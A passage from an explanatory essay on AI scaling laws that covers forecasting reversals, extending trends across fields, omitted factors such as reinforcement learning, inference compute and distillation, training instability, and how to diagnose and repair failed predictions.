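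The scoring rule determines whether this error is visible. Suppose the actual number of cases is 100. A weaker model puts its 90th percentile at 300, and a stronger one puts it at 3,000. The pinball loss for that percentile is 0.1 times the overshoot, or 20 for the weaker model and 290 for the stronger. Both may do equally well if asked only whether there will be more than 50 cases. On yes-or-no questions about the same FreeCiv games, higher-ECI models tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.45. A researcher who used only such questions would have concluded that the index predicts forecasting skill well.

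The pattern also appeared in real data on COVID-19, American house prices and hyperinflation, with correlations between −0.54 and −0.67. Merrill and colleagues chose these cases because the trend had broken, which puts any forecaster who extends a trend at a disadvantage. Their measles data are more convincing because they include all 1,339 usable state-seasons from 1928 to 1962. The correlation for measles fell from 0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at 20 weeks. It did not reverse for influenza, which grows less explosively.

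Hiding the source of the numbers causes part of the effect. When the models in one comparison were told that the measles figures described a communicable disease, the correlation at 20 weeks went from −0.50 to −0.08. Naming the country and start date turned the COVID-19 correlation positive. Naming the hyperinflation data made no difference, although the models recognised the crisis in 46 of 48 tries when asked directly. The reversal does limit what the index predicts, but users who give the model ordinary background information will often see a smaller reversal.

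The index can't show which feature of the stronger models causes the problem, because size, training methods and release date tend to change together. A comparison within Llama 3.1 helps separate them. On the simulated epidemics, both greater size and the training that turns a base model into an assistant made the long-range forecasts worse. That training increased the error at least tenfold in 41% of epidemics for the 70-billion-parameter model and 63% for the 405-billion-parameter one. It had no such effect in the control with steady growth.

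### Carrying a trend from one field to another

Even when general progress improves performance in two fields, it can do so at very different speeds. Ruan and colleagues express a model's ability at a task as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. This gives a common scale for comparing their fitted curves:

| Task | Log-odds gained per tenfold increase in compute | Compute for a score of 50% | Increase from 10% to 90% |
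|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 5.50 | 4.2×10^22 FLOP | 6 times |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.22 | 1.0×10^23 FLOP | 95 times |
| GSM8K, reasoning step by step | 2.04 | 5.1×10^23 FLOP | 140 times |
| GSM8K, direct answer | 1.09 | 2.4×10^25 FLOP | 11,000 times |

The last two rows use the same questions and differ only in how the model answers. On the fitted curves, raising the score from 10% to 90% takes a 140-fold increase in compute with step-by-step answers and about an 11,000-fold increase with direct answers, so predicting direct-answer performance from the step-by-step rate would greatly underestimate the compute needed. The direct-answer figures are uncertain because they extend far beyond the largest Llama 2 model, but the slopes already differ by almost a factor of two.

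METR's time horizon makes fields easier to compare because its unit is human working time. A forecast for a new field depends on its current horizon and doubling time, and either can differ between fields. In an invented example, models have a horizon of 8 hours in software and 30 minutes in another field, and the software horizon doubles every four months. If the other field has the same doubling time, it stays 16 months behind. If its horizon doubles every eight months, the ratio between the two horizons grows from 16 to 64 over the next 16 months.

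A team can test the transfer by registering the doubling time from the old field, measuring one model in the new field to set the starting point, and then predicting the horizons of later models. The test has to run long enough to distinguish plausible rates. After eight months, doubling times of four and eight months give horizons that differ by only a factor of two, which could easily be within measurement error. After two years, they differ by a factor of eight. The team should also choose the tasks in advance, because the FreeCiv results show that even within one field, a more capable model can do better on some forecasts and worse on others.

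## Finding the omitted factor behind a failed prediction

A scaling law's forecast for a new field, developer or model generation can be wrong because the law omits a factor that affects the result. The law may still have passed every test on the models used to fit it, because the omitted factor rose with compute in all of them. It then fails for the first developer whose models don't follow that pattern.

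### How a missing factor changes the slope

Suppose the log-odds of a benchmark score depend on training compute C and on a second factor z that nobody recorded:

log-odds = a + b·log₁₀ C + g·z

Here b is the gain from ten times the compute when z stays the same, and g is the gain from one more unit of z. If z rises by d units, on average, with each tenfold increase in compute, a line fitted to compute alone has the slope

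fitted slope = b + g·d

Say that b is 0.5 and that the unrecorded factor adds another 0.3 per tenfold increase, so the fitted slope is 0.8. A developer without that factor has a model that scores 50% and plans larger ones:

| Increase in compute | Forecast (slope 0.8) | Result (slope 0.5) | Miss in points | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 69% | 62% | 7 | 0.3 |
| 100 times | 83% | 73% | 10 | 0.6 |
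| 1,000 times | 92% | 82% | 10 | 0.9 |

The prediction error seems to level off when measured in percentage points but keeps growing in log-odds, so a team should look for patterns in log-odds. Testing more models from the original developers would only narrow the confidence interval around 0.8, a slope that is correct only for those developers.

If developers instead use a helpful method mostly on their small models, d is negative and the fitted slope is too shallow. If z is unrelated to compute, the fitted slope is correct, but the models of a developer with an unusual value of z score above or below the line by the same amount at every size.

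Recording the factor solves the problem only if it sometimes varied separately from compute. If z and log C have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of b is 1/√(1 − 0.95²), or about 3.2, times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Training every model at 20 tokens per parameter causes a similar problem, because model size and training data then increase together. A few runs that change only one of the two factors are more useful for separating their effects than many runs that change both.

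*Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted the loss formula to historical models, multiplying N and D by efficiency factors that grow steadily with the calendar date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that some developers have better methods than the date implies, and that the quality of their methods may influence how much compute they buy. If developers with better methods buy more compute, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to compute. If they buy less, the error has the opposite sign. The original paper also acknowledges that it can't separate better data from more efficient use of data, so even an unbiased time trend would not identify the factor behind it.

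### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A scaling law based on pretraining compute omits this stage. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. An omitted factor that grows this fast among the leading models can easily distort a fitted slope.

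Khatri and colleagues also fitted a scaling law to this stage. For one model and one set of problems, the share of correct answers R after C units of reinforcement-learning compute is

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In an invented example, two recipes start at 20% and have B = 1. Recipe X has a ceiling of 50% and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours, and recipe Y has a ceiling of 60% and a C_mid of 3,000. After 1,000 hours X leads by 35% to 30%, but after 100,000 hours Y leads by 59% to 50%. The team saw such reversals in practice. For example, letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling.

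Their largest test trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely matched the rest. A larger mixture-of-experts model followed the curve fitted to its first 16,000 hours up to 45,000 hours. These results are good, but the curves were extrapolated to only 2 and 2.8 times the compute, compared with 275 times for Delphi. The 1,000 test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. Three repeats of one recipe gave an error margin of 0.02 for the ceiling, so a smaller difference between two recipes may be chance.

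One experiment shows that the effect of a choice can depend on the rest of the recipe. Calculating the model's last layer in FP32 raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 under the team's starting recipe, but removing that change from the final recipe made little difference to the same 8-billion-parameter model. A correction for numerical precision estimated from one developer's recipe could therefore be far too large for another's.

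In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested such curves on tasks outside the training problems. They trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems and a second on the same problems plus 5,000 in coding. They fitted the curve above, which has a ceiling, and a straight line in log compute to the first 200 steps of each run. Both fitted closely, with an average R² above 0.99. They then continued the runs to step 350, using nearly twice the compute. The mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off and was better predicted by the curve. Forecasts were generally accurate for mathematics but much less reliable for coding and planning.

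Reinforcement learning can help one developer's model and harm another's. Training on the same 48,000 problems changed the scores of Qwen and Google's Gemma 3 in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics, so a law with a single coefficient for reinforcement learning would have the wrong sign for one of them.

The effect also depends on the pretraining that came before. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* used chess to study this, because small models can learn it and a program can check every move. The chess study gave models of four sizes different amounts of pretraining on human games, then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. Its law for the share of puzzles solved is

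score = f(L) + g(N, T)·(log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL is the reinforcement-learning compute and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the score at C_ref, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C_RL beyond that. g rose with the logarithm of T (correlation 0.84) and, more weakly, with model size. For the smallest model, with 20 million parameters, the best share of the budget for reinforcement learning also rose, from 5% to 32%, as the total budget grew.

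Developers who follow that advice will increase both kinds of compute together, which biases a law based on pretraining alone. A one-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern in mathematics, though its 14 checkpoints all came from one pretraining run. Outsiders can rarely apply the chess law to another developer's models because it requires the pretraining loss.

Leaving out a term for post-training will distort predictions more on some benchmarks than on others. Zhang and colleagues compared developers' original base models with the curve for the best fine-tuned models. The base models were close to the curve on MMLU-Pro, which relies heavily on knowledge, but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Later models also beat the old curves most often on those last two benchmarks, which suggests better post-training as a cause but doesn't prove it.

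### Compute used while answering

A model that reasons at length before it answers uses more compute per question, and training compute does not include this extra compute. A model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP to write one token, so a model with 70 billion parameters uses 7×10^13 FLOP for an answer of 500 tokens and 2.8×10^15 for one of 20,000, or 40 times as much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. With the slope of 0.79 that Mertens and colleagues found, that would raise a score from 50% to 69% with no change in the recorded training compute.

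No single factor can convert scores from one answering budget to another. Some evaluators let a model try each problem N times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of success is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Consider a test with two problems. Model A solves each problem in 10% of attempts. Model B solves one problem in 60% of attempts and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, B is expected to solve 30% of the problems and A 10%, but with 20 attempts per problem, A is expected to solve 88% at least once and B 50%.

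Cheng and colleagues found this reversal in real models. After reinforcement learning, models most often scored higher with one attempt and lower with 1,024, especially in mathematics. BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, was an exception. Both scores rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. When the two scores move in opposite directions, a law fitted to single attempts could forecast the wrong ranking for a user who makes a thousand attempts.

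Testing whether the omitted factor is the compute a model uses to answer is inexpensive because it needs no training. The evaluator runs the old and new models with the same limit on tokens and attempts, then repeats the test at two or three other limits. If the prediction error disappears at equal limits, a difference in this compute probably explains it. A model trained to reason at length may do badly under a tight limit, so the evaluator should publish the whole curve of score against tokens.

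### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The student's training compute doesn't include the teacher's, so the student can look remarkably efficient. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the possible reasons some developers get more from their compute, but they can't separate this from other reasons with their data.

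Developers mostly distil into small models, which makes the fitted slope of score against compute too shallow. Suppose distillation adds 0.6 log-odds to the scores of models trained with 10^23 FLOP and nothing to those trained with 10^25. Over those two tenfold steps, a true slope of 0.5 log-odds per step would appear to be 0.2. A developer without a teacher model would then gain more from additional compute than the fitted law predicts, although its small models would start from lower scores.

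The benefit also depends on the student. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on 40,000 correct mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-32B. The Qwen student improved on some knowledge and planning tasks but got worse in many other areas. The Gemma student got worse in every area tested outside mathematics. The researchers attribute the difference to the solutions being closer to how the Qwen student already reasoned. But their Gemma model had already been through instruction training and their Qwen model had not, so Gemma may have started with more abilities that the new training could weaken. Adding a second teacher from the Gemma family would help decide between these explanations.

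A team that controls the training can measure the effect of a teacher model with two small runs on the same problems, one using the teacher's solutions and one using solutions from another source. An outsider can only record whether the developer disclosed a teacher and check whether prediction errors differ between models with and without a disclosed teacher. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's is a poor correction, because one teacher can serve many students and each student gains only part of the teacher's capability.

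### Improvements that depend on scale

Researchers often express a better training method as a compute factor, as if the saving were the same at every scale. If a method makes compute k times as effective, it adds b·log₁₀ k to the log-odds everywhere and leaves the slope alone. If the saving itself grows as k·C^δ, then

log-odds = a + b·log₁₀ k + b(1 + δ)·log₁₀ C

The slope rises from b to b(1 + δ), so with b = 0.5 and δ = 0.3 it becomes 0.65. A team that measures the saving only on small models will underestimate the saving on large ones.

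Gundlach and colleagues looked for such methods by training small models with and without important innovations. They compared a modern transformer, an early-style transformer and an LSTM, a type of network common in language modelling before transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The two transformers improved at nearly the same rate with more compute, so changes to transformers since 2017 seem to save a roughly constant proportion of compute.

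Multiplying the savings measured for each improvement separately gave a predicted advantage of 21.7 times over the LSTM, but combining the improvements gave only 7.9 times in the same experiments. A law that adds a separately measured term for every innovation would therefore overestimate the combined gain.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that better methods cut compute needs about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold reduction by extending their trends to 2023 compute levels. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that reduction comes from two changes whose benefit grows with scale: switching from LSTMs to transformers and dividing compute better between model size and data.

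That total is much less certain than the results of the small experiments. The largest transformer in those experiments had 29 million parameters and would use about 10^17 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter. Reaching the 1.3×10^22 FLOP assumed for 2023 therefore means extrapolating about 100,000-fold, and over that range an error of 0.1 in δ changes the estimated saving by a factor of 3.2. Better tuning of the LSTMs could also shrink the gap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated algorithmic progress from public model data but had too few starting models at widely different scales to test whether the gains depend on compute.

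The choice of reference model also affects the apparent trend. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. Their advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year because each new model is larger, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about two times. A developer that already uses transformers should not add the 63% to its forecast.

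### Instability that appears only in a large run

A scaling law's predictions depend on the larger run training successfully, which small runs can't guarantee. Marin reused the recipe of its 8-billion-parameter model for its 32-billion-parameter one. The recipe had been stable at 8 billion and in a trial at 70 billion. At 32 billion, the loss spiked far more often, but for about the first 70,000 steps it recovered each time. By step 80,000, after 2.7 trillion tokens, the team could no longer prevent damaging spikes.

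The team tried limiting the size of the gradients (the signals used to update the network), then limiting the size of the updates, and skipping steps with unusually large updates. These measures softened the spikes at best. Rebuilding the optimiser's records from a good checkpoint helped for a few thousand steps. Switching to the Muon optimiser also failed, but the team had not tuned it for this model, so the failure is only weak evidence against it.

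QK-Norm finally solved the problem. A transformer compares a vector for each token, called a query, with other tokens' vectors, called keys. QK-Norm rescales both before the comparison, which stops the scores from growing too large. The team kept the old weights, added QK-Norm and gradually raised the learning rate again. The loss jumped at first, but it recovered within about 10 billion tokens and stopped spiking.

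This shows that QK-Norm fixed the problem, but its absence may not have been the only cause. Marin notes that Meta seems to have trained larger Llama 3 models without it, so different settings might also have worked. Hardware probably did not cause the final breakdown, because the run had been on the same group of chips since step 21,010.

The 70-billion-parameter trial was stable, but the 32-billion-parameter run also looked acceptable for a long time, so a trial has to last long enough for the problem to develop. When a large run fails, the test that needs the least compute is to continue from a good checkpoint with one change. A sensible minimum would be 5,000 steps, because one remedy appeared to work for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. For Marin, that was about 6% of the training already done.

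### The order of diagnosis

A team should start with the measurement, because it takes the least work to check. During its final training phase, the same Marin model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K. The result looked much more reasonable with a different prompt format. The Marin team found that GSM8K test questions had leaked into the training data in that format. The standard format includes calculation marks in its worked answers, and the model had learned the format without them, so the leak had lowered its official score. The team repeated the phase with different mathematics data and a better shuffling method, and the score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%.

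The shuffling problem was another false alarm about the model. Near step 190,000, the training loss shifted suddenly and stayed at its new level, but the validation loss didn't change, which pointed to the order of the training data as the cause. A team forecasting training loss should check whether the validation loss is off by a similar amount.

The next step is to compare the miss with ordinary variation. If the forecast has a standard error of 0.10 log-odds and repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.10, the expected error for one new run is

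√(0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.14

A miss of 0.15 needs no special explanation. A miss of 0.30 is about twice the expected error and deserves one.

If the miss is real, the team plots it against compute, release date and task. The pattern narrows down the causes:

| Pattern of misses in log-odds | Likely causes | Cheapest test |
|---|---|---|
| The same at every size | Better or worse data, a method with a constant saving, a fixed post-training recipe | Two small runs that differ only in the suspected factor |
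| Larger at larger sizes | Reinforcement learning that grew with compute, scale-dependent methods, poorly tuned small models | The same pair of runs at two sizes |
| Larger for later models | New post-training, longer answers, leaked questions | Old and new models with equal answering limits, then new post-training on an old base model |
| Only on some tasks | Specialised training, distillation, leaked questions, prompt format | New questions and a second prompt format, then a short training run on the suspected data |
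| Sudden, with loss spikes | Instability, faulty data or a hardware fault | A restart from a good checkpoint with one change |

Testing the base model separately helps diagnose most of these patterns. If its score misses a forecast made for base models, the cause lies in pretraining or in the measurement. If only the finished model misses its forecast, the team can concentrate on post-training and the compute used to answer.

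The team can't distinguish the first two patterns from a miss at a single size, so it needs results at several sizes. With three sizes, each ten times the last, and an error of 0.14 at each, the standard error of the trend in the misses is 0.14/√2, or 0.10. That is small enough to detect the change of 0.3 in the opening example. Models from different developers are much less informative. Even models from the same developer differ by about 0.5 log-odds at equal compute, which raises the standard error to 0.35.

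The best small experiment for testing a suspected change in slope has four runs, with and without the factor at each of two model sizes. Suppose the factor adds 0.1 log-odds to the small model and 0.4 to a model with ten times the compute. The difference of 0.3 is the factor's contribution to the slope, the same as in the opening example. If the factor adds 0.25 at both sizes, it shifts the line without changing its slope. If each run has a standard deviation of 0.10, the difference has a standard error of 0.20, so four single runs would not be convincing. Running four seeds for each combination would halve the standard error. Using models 100 times apart in compute would instead double the expected difference to 0.6.

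Drift over time needs more care because developers change many things at once. Applying a current post-training recipe to an old base model separates the effects of pretraining and post-training. If the old model then matches the new ones at equal compute, pretraining has probably not improved much for that task. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change in the slope between release periods, although later models scored higher at equal compute. Their slope estimate is uncertain enough that they could have missed a moderate change.

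### Repairing the law without hiding the failure

A team can explain away any failed prediction by adding enough factors to its model. If it tries ten irrelevant factors and tests each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the data cover only five developers, a model with four developer-level factors can reproduce all five averages exactly, even if none of those factors caused the differences.

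A closer fit also does not guarantee a better forecast, as Li and Maddison's comparison showed. Zhang and colleagues' most flexible curve fitted each period slightly better than the simple S-shaped one but had a slightly larger coverage error on the next period's models.

A team should add a factor to the scaling law only if a controlled run supports it, and should report every factor it tried. Once the team has used the result of the failed forecast to repair the law, that result is fitting data and can't also confirm the repair. To test the repaired law, the team needs to preregister a new forecast for a model it didn't use in the diagnosis.

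The most useful new test is one where the old and repaired laws predict different scores. In the opening example, for a model with ten times the compute and no increase in the missing factor, one law predicts 69% and the other 62%. On a test with 1,000 questions, sampling error alone is about 1.5 points, so the result could show which law is closer if seed variation is also small. Testing another model with both high compute and a high value of the missing factor would be less useful, because both laws predict nearly the same score.
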